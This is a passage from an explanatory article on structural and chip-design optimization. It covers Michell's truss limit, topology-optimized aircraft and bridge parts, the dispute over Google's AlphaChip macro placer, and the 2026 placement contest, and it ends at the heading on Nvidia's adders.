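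The Australian engineer Anthony Michell worked out in 1904 how light any framework of bars could be. A bar of length l with a force N in it needs a volume of at least |N|l/σ. Imagine moving every point in space slightly, in such a way that no line anywhere becomes longer or shorter by more than a fraction ε. If the framework is in balance, the work W that the load does during this movement equals the work done on the bars, which is at most ε times the sum of |N|l. The total volume V therefore satisfies

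V ≥ W/(εσ)

Every such movement gives a lower bound on the volume of any possible framework, and the largest of these bounds is Michell's limit. For the hanging bar, a uniform stretch moves the load by εL, and the formula gives FL/σ.

Michell's lightest frameworks are mostly unattainable, because replacing a few bars with more, thinner ones typically keeps saving a little weight, without end. Olbermann notes in *Michell trusses in two dimensions as a Gamma-limit of optimal design problems* (2017) that Michell already knew the problem has no exact solution in general. Even good approximations with a finite number of bars are difficult to construct, according to *Michell-Prager type truss structures constructed from integrable discrete power function* (2026).

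The limit also applies only to structures made of bars. Sigmund, Aage and Andreassen point out in *On the (non-)optimality of Michell structures* (2016) that frames can be far from the stiffest use of a given amount of material. A sheet can carry tension in two directions with the same metal, whereas a net of bars needs separate metal for each. Olbermann proved that in two dimensions, the problem of finding the stiffest structure becomes Michell's problem as the weight approaches zero, so the two agree for very sparse structures.

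### A wing and a bridge girder

Aage, Andreassen and colleagues (2017), in *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design*, used the density method to design the inside of a full-size airliner wing, with more than a hundred times as many elements as earlier work. The result resembles the bone inside a bird's beak. They estimated that it would weigh 2 to 5% less than wings now in use, which would save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft per year. The wing exists only as a computed design, and all the work of manufacturing it remains to be done.

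The beam calculation predicts a gain of about this size. In an airliner's wing, the upper and lower skins carry most of the bending, and internal walls called spars join them, so the metal is already close to its theoretically ideal position. Engineers have also spent decades adjusting its thickness from root to tip. The optimization could not change the wing's outer shape, because that is set by aerodynamic requirements.

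Three years later, a related team redesigned the deck girder of Turkey's Osman Gazi Bridge, which opened in 2016 with a main span of 1,550 metres (Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues, 2020, *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*). The girder is a closed steel box with crosswise walls, called diaphragms, every few metres, a concept that has changed little in 60 years. The baseline is a recent design by specialists at the firm COWI, which also took part in the study.

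The search distributed steel among 2.1 billion elements over 400 rounds, while the team raised p from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.25. This took 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores. The result was far too intricate for a steelworks to build. It was also too coarse to be a final design, because its elements were up to 17 mm across and the real girder has plates as thin as 6 mm. It filled more than twice as much of the available space as the real girder's steel does. Baandrup and colleagues therefore used it as a sketch, picking out its main features by eye and drawing a simpler girder with six diaphragms per 25-metre section instead of five. Four of the six curve toward the cables that hold up the deck.

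With the same amount of steel, this girder was 12.7% stiffer than the original, which the team counts as a 12.7% weight saving. The saving rose to 28.4% when they also used a program to set the plate thicknesses.

Part of that saving did not require the new layout. An earlier study saved 13.8% by optimizing the thicknesses of the conventional girder. If the original weighs 100, the optimized conventional girder weighs 86.2 and the optimized new one 71.6, so the new layout saves 17% compared with the optimized conventional girder. About half of the total 28.4% saving therefore comes from thickness alone. Some of that half depends on allowing plates as thin as 4 mm, a limit that the stiffening ribs reached in both studies. Baandrup and colleagues call 13.8% an upper bound for the conventional design, but it is the best result of one search, so the largest possible saving is at least 13.8% and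 may be higher.

### The jet-engine bracket

In 2013 General Electric and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, offered $20,000 in prizes for a titanium bracket redesigned to weigh 30% less. The winner, Indonesian engineer M. Arie Kurniawan, cut its weight by 84%, from 2,033 grams to 327. *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge*, the company's own account by Carter, Erno and colleagues, gives rounder figures of 1.8 kg for the original weight and 80% for the reduction, but the saving it reports, 1.7 kg per engine, fits the more precise figures.

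Nearly 700 people entered GE's competition to redesign the bracket. The new bracket had to fit inside the outline of the old one, use the same titanium alloy and bear four specified loads without permanent deformation. GE simulated the lightest entries until ten had passed, then printed those ten and loaded them in a test machine. The top three showed no measurable permanent deformation, but some of the other seven did.

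The contest is better evidence about the old bracket than about topology optimization, because entrants could use any method. According to GrabCAD's *And the winners are*, the H-beam inspired Kurniawan's design. An H-beam is a common version of the two strips in the beam calculation, with a thin wall in place of the diagonals.

The original bracket was easy to lighten. GE had machined it from titanium bar and knew before the contest that a lighter part would do the job. The bracket supports the weight of the engine's cowling during servicing and plays no part in running the engine. Few firms would pay for months of an expert's time to perfect such a part. Machining also makes weight expensive to remove, because each pocket takes time to cut and tools can't reach enclosed hollows. A heavy bracket can therefore be a sensible design when the goal is low cost, even if it looks poor when judged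 by weight.

3D printing reverses this because a printer adds metal only where the design needs it. Additive Manufacturing's *GE Contest Winner* describes the contest as moving the bracket from machining to printing, so the 84% is largely a gain from removing a constraint. It is unclear how much of that gain required printing. Carter and colleagues write that some of the winning designs did not require it, although several had features that would be expensive to make any other way. A second contest for machined brackets would have settled the question.

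The same difficulty affects newer work that engineers have built and tested. In 2026 Sepideh Ebad Sichani and Xin Ning at the University of Illinois printed wing sections with an optimized interior modelled on vulture bones and loaded them. The university's *Researchers mimicked bird bones to create lightweight, high-performance structures* reports that these sections were 48 to 54% more structurally efficient than printed sections with more traditional internal walls. If efficiency here means load carried per unit of material, the same load would need 32 to 35% less material. This gain was measured, unlike that of the 2017 airliner wing, but the baseline was a simplified wing interior made for comparison, which no manufacturer had spent years refining. Plastics Engineering (2026) adds that traditional methods cannot produce the bone-like shapes, so a fair comparison for an aircraft maker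 would have to include the cost and reliability of printing them.

### What other requirements take back

Compliance is a proxy. It measures how far a structure gives way under load and ignores most of the ways in which structures fail.

One of these is buckling, the sudden sideways collapse of something slender under compression. For a given length and cross-sectional shape, the load at which a column buckles is proportional to the square of its cross-sectional area. Ten thin columns with the same total area as one thick column can therefore carry only a tenth as much before they buckle, unless they are braced. Michell's frameworks and many computed layouts have thin members like these. The stress at which a flat plate buckles is also proportional to the square of its thickness, so thinning it from 6 mm to 4 mm lowers that stress by 56%. Baandrup and colleagues left buckling to later studies,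 along with vibration in the wind, which a lighter deck may make worse. They expect their conclusions to hold, but the deck will probably need some of the steel added back.

Metal can also crack under repeated loads that would do no harm if applied once. In welded steel, the number of cycles before failure falls roughly with the cube of the stress, so 10% more stress shortens the life by about a quarter. The new bridge girder may lose little of its weight saving to fatigue, because its highest stresses were no greater than the old one's. The bracket is at greater risk, because GE's rules allowed stresses up to the point of permanent deformation and set no fatigue test. Yet GE (2013) said when announcing the finalists that such brackets have to withstand significant vibration in flight. Titanium parts that must last for millions of cycles normally work at much lower stresses, and the rough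 surfaces and small pores of printed metal reduce the safe level further.

Certification adds requirements that a simple search does not include. Aviation rules require a structure to hold 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service and to remain safe with a crack that inspectors have not yet found. Designers often meet the second requirement by giving each load another path to follow if one member breaks. A search that considers only a single load tends to remove the spare path because it adds weight. For a single load and a fixed set of possible joints, at least one of the lightest possible trusses has no redundant bars, so losing any one bar can make it collapse. Engineers can include damaged versions of the structure in the search as additional load cases, which makes the optimum heavier.

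Reports differ on how much weight topology optimization removed from the leading-edge ribs of the Airbus A380, which hold the front of the wing in shape. Thue (2010) reports that five engineers redesigned 13 ribs in seven weeks and removed 1,100 pounds (500 kg), more than 40% of the baseline. Altair, which supplied the software, also gives a saving of over 500 kg per aircraft in *Airbus A380 Weight Reduction through Optimization*. But Kocvara (2003), in *Design of ribs in the leading edge of Airbus A380*, gives a saving of about 15 to 20% compared with a traditional design. Kocvara's page shows two ribs based on the results of a different program, MOPED, and a prototype that the manufacturer had made.

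These figures can't all share a baseline. If 500 kg was more than 40% of the old ribs' weight, they weighed less than 1,250 kg, but if it was 15 to 20%, they weighed between 2,500 and 3,300 kg. Perhaps the larger percentage is measured against an early draft and the smaller one against a rib that engineers had already tuned by conventional means. In that case, the smaller one better indicates how much weight can still be removed from a mature design, and it is close to the 17% that the new layout saved in the bridge girder.

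### From one part to the whole aircraft

The table below applies Amdahl's arithmetic to these savings. The aircraft figures are shares of takeoff weight, assumed to be 65 tonnes for a Boeing 737 (the figure Carter and colleagues use) and about 560 tonnes for an A380. They also assume that a wing makes up a tenth of its aircraft's weight.

| Structure | Saving in the part | Saving in the whole |
|---|---|---|
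| Jet-engine bracket, one on each of two engines | 84% | 0.005% of a Boeing 737 |
| A380 leading-edge ribs | 15–20%, or over 40% | 0.09% of an A380 |
| Airliner wing (estimate) | 2–5% | 0.2–0.5% of the aircraft |
| Suspension-bridge girder (calculated) | 28.4% | 12% of the bridge's steel |

Cutting the wing's weight by 2 to 5% saves an aircraft 40 to 100 times as much weight as cutting the bracket's by 84%. Engineers put the most effort into the heaviest parts, so in a mature aircraft those parts tend to have the least room for further percentage reductions, and the large percentage reductions remain in parts that add little to the total weight.

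A lighter bridge deck also saves material elsewhere, because it needs lighter cables, towers and anchorages. Baandrup and colleagues estimate that removing 8,200 tonnes of steel from the girder would save 13,000 tonnes in the whole bridge, or 19% of its steel. Their figure for concrete, 19,000 cubic metres, looks like a misprint, since their percentages and carbon total both imply about 29,000. The effect grows with the span, because the bridge's own weight makes up more of the load. On the bridges of more than 3 km proposed for Norway, Italy and Indonesia, that share would be over 90%.

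Reducing the weight of an aircraft part can also allow weight savings elsewhere, but a bracket is too small to allow many. Carter and colleagues calculate that savings like Kurniawan's on every airliner in the world would be worth $37 million to $71 million a year in fuel. GE said in 2013 that 3D printing could take 1,000 pounds out of a single engine, which is about 8% of the 12,800-pound weight of its GEnx engine. Kurniawan's bracket saves 3.76 pounds, so saving 1,000 pounds would take about 266 such brackets on each engine.

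## Did reinforcement learning lay out chips better than engineers and older software?

Engineers who lay out a computer chip have to fill a fixed area well, much like the designers of a bridge girder, but they must place each component whole and can't spread it thinly as the density method spreads steel. In 2021 a team at Google announced that a system trained by reinforcement learning had done part of this job in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as or better than those that took engineers months. Google has since used the system, now called AlphaChip, on several generations of its own AI processors. Outside researchers who tested it on public designs found that older software did better, and the two sides still disagree about whether those tests were fair.

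### The placement problem

A large chip contains dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block holds up to several hundred macros, most of them memories, and far more standard cells, which are small logic gates. Macro placement means choosing a position for every macro. Software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and routes the wires. Engineers can measure power, performance and area (PPA) only after these steps. A poor placement can lead to long wires, which delay signals and waste power, or force too many wires through the same narrow channel. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers who place macros by hand, wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate the layout, and revise it for months.

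No search can wait 72 hours for each score, so automatic placers use a proxy, most commonly half-perimeter wirelength. For each net (a set of pins that wires must connect), the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the pins and adds its width to its height:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

A net with pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) scores 3 + 5 = 8, which is the shortest total length of horizontal and vertical wire that could connect those pins.

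Placement software was already decades old when Google's team began working on the problem. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, writes in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that simulated annealing dominated until the mid-1990s, and that analytical placers, which use gradients to move all the components at once, took the lead on large circuits in the 2000s. RePlAce, an analytical placer from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treats components as electric charges that push one another apart while the wires hold them together.

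### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip first uses standard software to group the small cells into clusters, which reduces the number of pieces from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. It divides the block into a grid of up to 128 by 128 squares. A neural network then places the macros one at a time, each on the centre of a square. At each step the network receives the netlist, the layout so far and the next macro, and it outputs a probability for every square that the macro could legally occupy. After all the macros are placed, a simple simulation positions the clusters by treating wires as springs that pull connected pieces together.

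Only then does the network receive a reward:

R = −(W + λC + γD)

W is the estimated wirelength, C the estimated congestion and D the density of the most crowded areas. The sum in brackets is the proxy cost. Mirhoseini and colleagues set λ and γ to 0.01, but most later evaluations have used 0.5 for both. The formula has no term for timing, meaning whether signals arrive before the next clock tick.

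There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 clusters on 1,000 squares. AlphaChip's main supposed advantage over annealing is that it learns from earlier designs. Annealing starts afresh on every chip, whereas Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained their network for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained network converged more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch.

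### What Google reported

The 2021 paper compares AlphaChip with Google's engineers on five TPU blocks. In the table below, the worst timing shortfall is how far the slowest signal misses its deadline, and the total shortfall is the sum of all the misses.

| TPU block | Wire, compared with engineers | Power, compared with engineers | Worst shortfall, engineers → AlphaChip (ps) | Total shortfall, engineers → AlphaChip (ns) |
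|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3% | −4.0% | 136 → 84 | 47.6 → 23.3 |
| 2 | −6.1% | −12.1% | 75 → 59 | 98.1 → 170 |
| 3 | +0.3% | −2.8% | 18 → 11 | 0.2 → 2.2 |
| 4 | −2.3% | +1.8% | 58 → 52 | 17.9 → 0.7 |
| 5 | −3.7% | +1.5% | 107 → 68 | 97.2 → 141 |

AlphaChip's worst timing shortfall was smaller than the engineers' on all five blocks, but its total shortfall was larger on three. It used 2.3% less wire and 3.1% less power on average, though the power saving falls to 0.9% without block 2. RePlAce used less wire than AlphaChip on three blocks, but its worst shortfall was larger on all five. The paper fairly describes AlphaChip's results as "superior or comparable", and the clearest gain is in the engineers' time.

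Google went on to use more AlphaChip layouts. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation, as well as seven in Google's Axion processor. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the TPU layouts used less wire than its engineers' own, by 3.2% in the v5e, 4.5% in the v5p and 6.2% in Trillium. Goldie and colleagues also describe a trial in May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placement tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Software licences prevented Google from naming the products or publishing the comparison in detail.

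Google's chip designers had a strong reason not to use poor layouts. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the designers' trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better. Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip's layouts where they could do little harm, since many blocks don't limit a chip's speed. The deployments show that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that the best available software would have done worse. Nobody outside Google can rerun the comparison because the TPU blocks are secret.

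### Charges and replies

The first challenge came from a second team at Google, whose paper "Stronger Baselines" argued that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of annealing. The team gave annealing two more kinds of move, a better way to choose the starting layout, and the same computing resources as AlphaChip. It tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. According to Markov, annealing usually found better layouts in less time, and AlphaChip's wirelength on the IBM circuits was about 20% worse than that of older methods.

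Google declined to publish the paper after an internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the claims. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip outperformed the stronger annealing. Google also fired Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote the paper, and he sued the company, alleging research fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegation and cite a Google investigator's statement that Chatterjee admitted having no evidence for it. The outcome of the lawsuit would not show which program places macros better.

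In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at UCSD published the first large test by outsiders. Google had released most of AlphaChip's code but supplied two important parts only as compiled programs, so the UCSD group reverse-engineered them. In their tests, a commercial placer from Cadence did best, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* (2024) gives runtimes of 32.31 hours for Google's code, 12.5 for annealing and 0.05 for Cadence. In the same article, Patrick Madden of Binghamton University uses the group's data to estimate that, on average across 18 designs, AlphaChip needed 35% more wire than RePlAce and annealing needed 17% more.

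Goldie and colleagues reply that the UCSD group never ran the method published in *Nature*. They say the group skipped pre-training, which they compare to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They add that the group gathered experience with 26 processes instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16, and stopped training too early. Its designs used 45 nm and 12 nm technology, whereas Google works at 7 nm and below, where wires become congested at lower densities, so a fair test on the older technology might have needed different weights in the proxy cost. Goldie and colleagues also consider it unreasonable to judge a method from 2020 against commercial software released years later.

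The UCSD group defended testing AlphaChip without pre-training. At the time, Google had not released a pre-trained network, and it stated in its instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. But the test was still incomplete, because it would underestimate AlphaChip if pre-training improves layouts.

Critics also charged that AlphaChip had help from commercial software. Before AlphaChip started, Google's code read in a rough layout made by a Synopsys tool and used it to form the clusters, a step that the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. The 2023 assessment found that starting from such a layout reduced wirelength by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues object that, for this comparison, the UCSD group placed every component at a single point, which produced useless clusters. Goldie's team left the step out on a newer TPU block and saw no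 loss of quality. A reader of *Communications of the ACM* pointed out that this block was only about 24% full, so even a poor method might have fit everything in.

In his article, Markov combined the two critical studies and accused the *Nature* paper of cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. More usefully, he explained that annealing can go back and swap two macros, whereas AlphaChip can't revise a move within a layout, and its coarse grid pushes small macros apart. On one IBM circuit, the grid-bound layout had a wirelength of 44.1, compared with 27.5 for RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues call the accusations baseless. They point out that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", one of the two studies under review. Those are serious omissions in an article presented as a meta-analysis.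 No one in this dispute is disinterested, since Google's authors have careers and a product at stake too, and Kahng helped to write RePlAce.

*Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023 and reviewed it again. A year later, the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by Google's authors, who also released a pre-trained network. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal's editor found little that needed correcting. The addendum included no results on public designs, so it did not settle which method was better.

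### The tests run again

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, repeated the work with most of Google's objections in mind. They used the pre-trained network that Google had released, raised the number of processes gathering experience from 26 to 256, and doubled the length of training. They stayed with eight GPUs because Google's researchers had written that eight gave good results. They also added designs in ASAP7, an academic model of 7 nm technology, and Google's 7 nm version of Ariane.

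They also improved the annealing. The program ran 80 copies of the search in parallel and, at nine points, replaced them all with duplicates of the best eight. Commercial software then completed every layout, including the wiring, so that they could compare the final power, performance and area. The table gives results for the three ASAP7 designs, which have 133, 220 and 324 macros. Wire length is relative to AlphaChip's, and timing is the total shortfall in nanoseconds.

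| Method | Ariane: wire, timing | BlackParrot: wire, timing | MemPool: wire, timing | Hours per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | baseline, 105 | baseline, 1,449 | baseline, 629 | 36–113 |
| Annealing | −12.6%, 141 | −18.2%, 425 | −1.1%, 941 | 10–11 |
| RePlAce | −9.6%, 124 | −24.3%, 590 | −3.6%, 820 | 0.02–0.6 |
| Cadence | −16.9%, 146 | −31.3%, 240 | −14.5%, 225 | 0.04–1.1 |
| Engineers | +16.5%, 82 | −26.6%, 357 | −9.7%, 193 | under 12 |

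Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip both from scratch and from Google's pre-trained network. The table shows the pre-trained version's results for the first two designs. For MemPool, it shows results from the only version that converged.

Across the nine combinations of design and technology, annealing used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and had a lower proxy cost in six. By the group's own count, AlphaChip had a smaller total timing shortfall in six. On the two larger designs, the engineers' layouts beat AlphaChip's on final power, performance and area in five of six cases. On Ariane, the smallest design, the engineers' layouts sometimes used more wire. Cadence's placer nearly always used the least wire.

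The wire results are much more reliable than the timing results. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane, the total timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Even runs with the same random seed differed. A single run is therefore weak evidence of which method gives better timing, including for the five TPU blocks in the *Nature* paper. Wirelength varied by only about 1.5% between runs, and ten annealing runs averaged 10.9% less wire than the nine AlphaChip runs.

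The total area of the standard cells also differed little between methods, by at most about 4% on the same design, so the 16% reduction that Google reported for its block 2 looks unusual. That block, or the engineers' layout of it, may have been exceptional.

Google was partly right that the 2023 tests handicapped AlphaChip by leaving out pre-training. On BlackParrot, a large design, starting from the released network cut AlphaChip's wire length by 16 to 31%, depending on the technology, compared with training from scratch. On the 7 nm Ariane, it saved only about 1%. Pre-training wasn't enough to put AlphaChip ahead. There was less support for the charge that AlphaChip depended on commercial software for a rough starting layout, because with the newer code and longer training it did about as well without that layout as with it.

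On Google's own version of Ariane, UCSD's AlphaChip runs reached proxy costs of 0.761 and 0.772, both better than Google's published reference of 0.787, so it is hard to argue that the group ran the software badly. Annealing reached 0.750 and used 14% less wire. When the group joined four copies of the design into one with 532 macros, AlphaChip took 189 hours, while annealing took 10 hours and used 12% less wire.

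Using newer commercial software in the comparison made little difference. Cadence was already selling its placer in 2019, and when Cheng and colleagues ran that year's version on the 7 nm Ariane, its layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's.

The updated assessment leaves out two things that could favour Google. It has no TPU blocks, because Google hasn't released any. It also tests AlphaChip with the original spring simulation, although Google now recommends positioning the clusters with DREAMPlace, a fast analytical placer. Cheng and colleagues excluded the DREAMPlace version from their main results because they wanted to judge the method *Nature* had published. They ran it on three designs at a reviewer's suggestion, but posted those results separately after the reviewers advised against including them in the paper. The assessment is therefore strong evidence about the 2021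 method, but weaker evidence about whatever Google's engineers use today.

Both sides may be reporting accurately. AlphaChip might use a few percent less wire than Google's engineers do on Google's blocks and still lose to other software on public ones. TPU blocks may be emptier or more regular than the public ones, and a team that has tuned a tool for years on one family of chips should get more out of it than outsiders can. The blind trial is the hardest result to reconcile with the UCSD data, because AlphaChip clearly beat two commercial placers in it. Neither the blocks nor the names of the placers are available, so nobody can work out why.

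### How well the proxy predicts the finished chip

Annealing and AlphaChip both minimize the proxy cost, so the value of either depends on whether a lower proxy cost leads to a better chip. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane, all with proxy costs below 1.0, and completed each one. They then compared the layouts' ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by final quality, using Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the chance that two rankings put a random pair of layouts in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

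| Final measurement | τ with proxy cost | Chance that the proxy picks the better of two layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wire | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total timing shortfall | 0.090 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst timing shortfall | 0.051 | 53% |

Choosing the layout with the lower proxy cost is barely better than chance at finding the one with better timing, which isn't surprising because the proxy has no timing term. Goldie and colleagues had criticized a similar study in the 2023 assessment for using a single 45 nm design and only layouts with low proxy costs. They also noted that machine learning often succeeds with imperfect proxies, as when language models learn by predicting the next word. Restricting the range of costs does weaken a correlation, and the proxy would probably be much better at separating good layouts from terrible ones. But a search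 mostly compares good layouts with each other, and the proxy gives little guidance there.

On the 7 nm BlackParrot, the engineers' layout had a proxy cost of 1.186, 31% worse than AlphaChip's 0.908, but once completed it had 27% less wire and a quarter of the total timing shortfall of AlphaChip's layout. An engineer who knows how data moves through a processor can keep the right memories together, even if the layout scores worse for crowding.

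Wirelength is only a proxy for the quality of a layout. On the three ASAP7 designs, Cadence's layouts used 15 to 31% less wire than AlphaChip's but only 0.2 to 4% less power, because the wires that a placer can shorten use only a minority of a chip's power. If the same is true of TPU blocks, the 6.2% reduction in wirelength that Google reports for Trillium would save less than 2% of a block's power. Google hasn't published a power figure.

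### Circuits with a known best layout

Comparing tools shows which is better, but not how close any of them comes to the best possible layout. The artificial circuits of Cong and colleagues avoid this problem because their minimum wire length is known. Suppose every cell is a square one unit wide and the program measures between centres. A net of two cells can't be shorter than 1, and a net of four can't be shorter than 2, which it reaches when the cells form a two-by-two square. If the test designer first packs the cells together and then adds only nets that are already as short as they can be, no other arrangement can shorten any of them, so the layout's total wire length is the minimum possible.

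These benchmarks let every net be as short as possible at once, which no real circuit does. In a real processor, moving a memory closer to one unit moves it further from another, and those conflicts make placement difficult. The difference matters because the excess wirelength that Cong and colleagues measured was much smaller on circuits with many long connections than on circuits with large blocks and empty space. Macro placement involves both features, so the benchmarks can support almost any estimate of how much room for improvement is left. They also leave out timing.

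An older test works with real circuits. Lars Hagen, Dennis Huang and Andrew Kahng proposed it in 1995 under the name "quantified suboptimality". Suppose a tool lays out a circuit with wirelength W₁. Anyone can then lay out k copies of the circuit by repeating that layout k times, for a total of k·W₁. If the tool's own layout of the k copies has a wirelength of W_k, then

α(k) = W_k/(k·W₁) − 1

A positive α means that the tool's layout was worse than one it could have produced by repeating its own layout of a single copy of the circuit. For four copies of Google's Ariane, Cheng and colleagues measured an α of 6.4% for annealing, 3.7% for AlphaChip, 2.8% for a human layout and −2.2% for RePlAce, which did relatively better on the four copies than on one.

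This floor is rigorous if the copies fit side by side, but it's usually far too low, because it is zero for any tool that is equally bad at every size. It was zero for AlphaChip on two copies of Ariane, although Cadence's placer laid out the same circuit with 20% less wire. Comparing tools gives a higher floor here, because Cadence's placer also used 20% less wire than the human layout on a single copy. The human layout's headroom in wirelength was therefore at least 20%. It could be much larger, since nobody has a useful lower bound on the wire a circuit of this kind needs.

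Tools can be compared only if everyone measures results the same way, and placement researchers have a poor record of doing so. In Rana, Bacchav and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarker*, Madden recalls asking a dozen groups in the late 1990s how they calculated wirelength. All of them said they used the standard method, but no standard existed, and differences in file format alone could change a result fourfold. Contests with independent checking began in 2005 and largely fixed this. Madden now sees the same confusion in work on machine learning. A 2023 paper reports a wirelength of 1.67 for ChiPFormer, a learned placer, while a 2025 paper reports 3.35. RePlAce scores about 2.15, so ChiPFormer is either well ahead of it or more than 50% worse, depending on the paper.

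### The 2026 placement contest

The chip-design software start-up Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading ran an open contest on macro placement in the spring of 2026. The rules, in their *macro place challenge 2026* (2026), allowed any method and up to an hour of computing per circuit. Entrants had to place the macros of the 17 IBM circuits without overlaps, and the organizers ranked them by average proxy cost, which is wirelength plus half the density plus half the congestion. RePlAce scored 1.4578 and annealing 2.1251.

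Shortly after the contest closed in May, 73 entries ranked ahead of RePlAce on the leaderboard, many of them from students, though the judges had not yet verified every score. The best verified score at that point was 0.9846. A team called Archgen later took first place with 0.9507, 35% below RePlAce's score and 55% below annealing's.

Archgen's program didn't use reinforcement learning, judging by a team member's account in Naveen Venkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. It generated many different starting layouts, kept the most promising and improved them with small moves, accepting only moves that lowered the exact proxy cost. The program accepted 2% of the roughly 11.7 million candidate moves recorded in the team's logs from GPU runs. Spreading the smaller macros apart before the search helped by leaving room for wires. The team also moved the clusters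 of standard cells along with the macros, whereas AlphaChip places the clusters with a spring simulation.

The 35% reduction shows that a mature tool left a lot of room for improvement on this particular objective, but RePlAce was built to shorten wires and spread components out, and nobody had tuned it for this formula. Venkat breaks down the score for a late version of the program, which totaled about 0.96. Wirelength contributed 0.076, or 8%, and congestion contributed 65%. Eliminating wirelength altogether would have improved that score by only 8%, so nearly all of the gain over RePlAce must have come from density and congestion.

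Annealing did optimize the proxy cost, but it still came out far behind. This is probably because the annealing baseline, like AlphaChip, can only put macros on grid squares, and the IBM circuits have hundreds of macros whose sizes vary as much as 33-fold. On the newer designs in the updated assessment, which have at most six macro sizes, annealing had a lower proxy cost than RePlAce every time. The contest's annealing score also seems to predate the UCSD group's improvements to its program.

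The organizers reserved the $20,000 grand prize for a second stage, in which the judges would test the seven entries with the best proxy scores on complete layouts of other designs, some hidden from the entrants. The judges would then compare timing and area, and disqualify any entry whose timing was worse than both baselines on any design. On the early leaderboard, the top seven proxy scores were within 3% of each other. Because the proxy predicts timing about as well as a coin toss, the seventh-placed entry had nearly as good a chance of winning the grand prize as the first.

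## How much can be saved in circuits that were already optimized?

Before placing a chip's gates, engineers have to decide which gates it needs. Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have all used AI for this step, on kinds of circuit that engineers have studied for decades. Nvidia's system cut the area of adders by 2% to 30%, depending on their width and speed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14%, although AMD had already spent years optimizing them.

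### From code to gates

Engineers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what each register, a small store for a few bits, will hold after the next clock tick. A synthesis tool translates the code into standard cells from the chip manufacturer's library. It simplifies the logic, chooses a size for each gate and adds buffers until every signal arrives before the next tick. Faster gates are larger, so the same code usually produces a larger circuit when the clock is faster.

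The tool can't explore very different circuits if the RTL code has already fixed the registers and arithmetic units, according to *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The code therefore limits which circuits the tool can explore, as the encoding does in a search, and rewriting it allows the tool to explore others.

The article's example is a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. If the code adds the products one after another, the circuit has a chain of 15 adders. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, still takes 15 adders, but no signal passes through more than four of them.

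The designer must also decide where to put the registers that divide the work between one clock tick and the next. Registers right after the multipliers must store 16 products of 16 bits each, or 256 bits. After one level of additions they store only 136 bits, and after two levels only 72. Placing them later saves area and power, but more work must then finish before the first tick.

Other rewrites let two operations share an adder if they never happen at the same time, although the extra switches and longer wires can cancel the saving. Floating-point arithmetic allows fewer rewrites because it rounds after each step, so changing the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101.

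### Proving that a rewrite behaves the same

Engineers use equivalence checkers to prove that a rewritten circuit always gives the same results as the original, because testing every input can take too long. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion a second would take about 585 years. If both versions have the same registers, the checker connects the same inputs to both and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A logic solver then looks for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the two versions are equivalent.

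Checking a rewrite is harder when it moves registers, because the two versions no longer store the same values at the same time. In sequential equivalence checking, the checker has to start both versions from reset, match the states of one to the states of the other, and prove that every permitted sequence of inputs gives acceptable outputs. If a rewrite removes a register that held a result while the next block was busy, the new circuit may pass every ordinary test and then lose data the first time the next block pauses. The proof can also fail to finish because there are too many states, which doesn't mean that the circuit is wrong.

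A rewrite can even change the timing deliberately. If a multiplier delivers its result after one tick instead of two, engineers may have to change any surrounding circuits designed for a two-tick delay.

### Nvidia's adders

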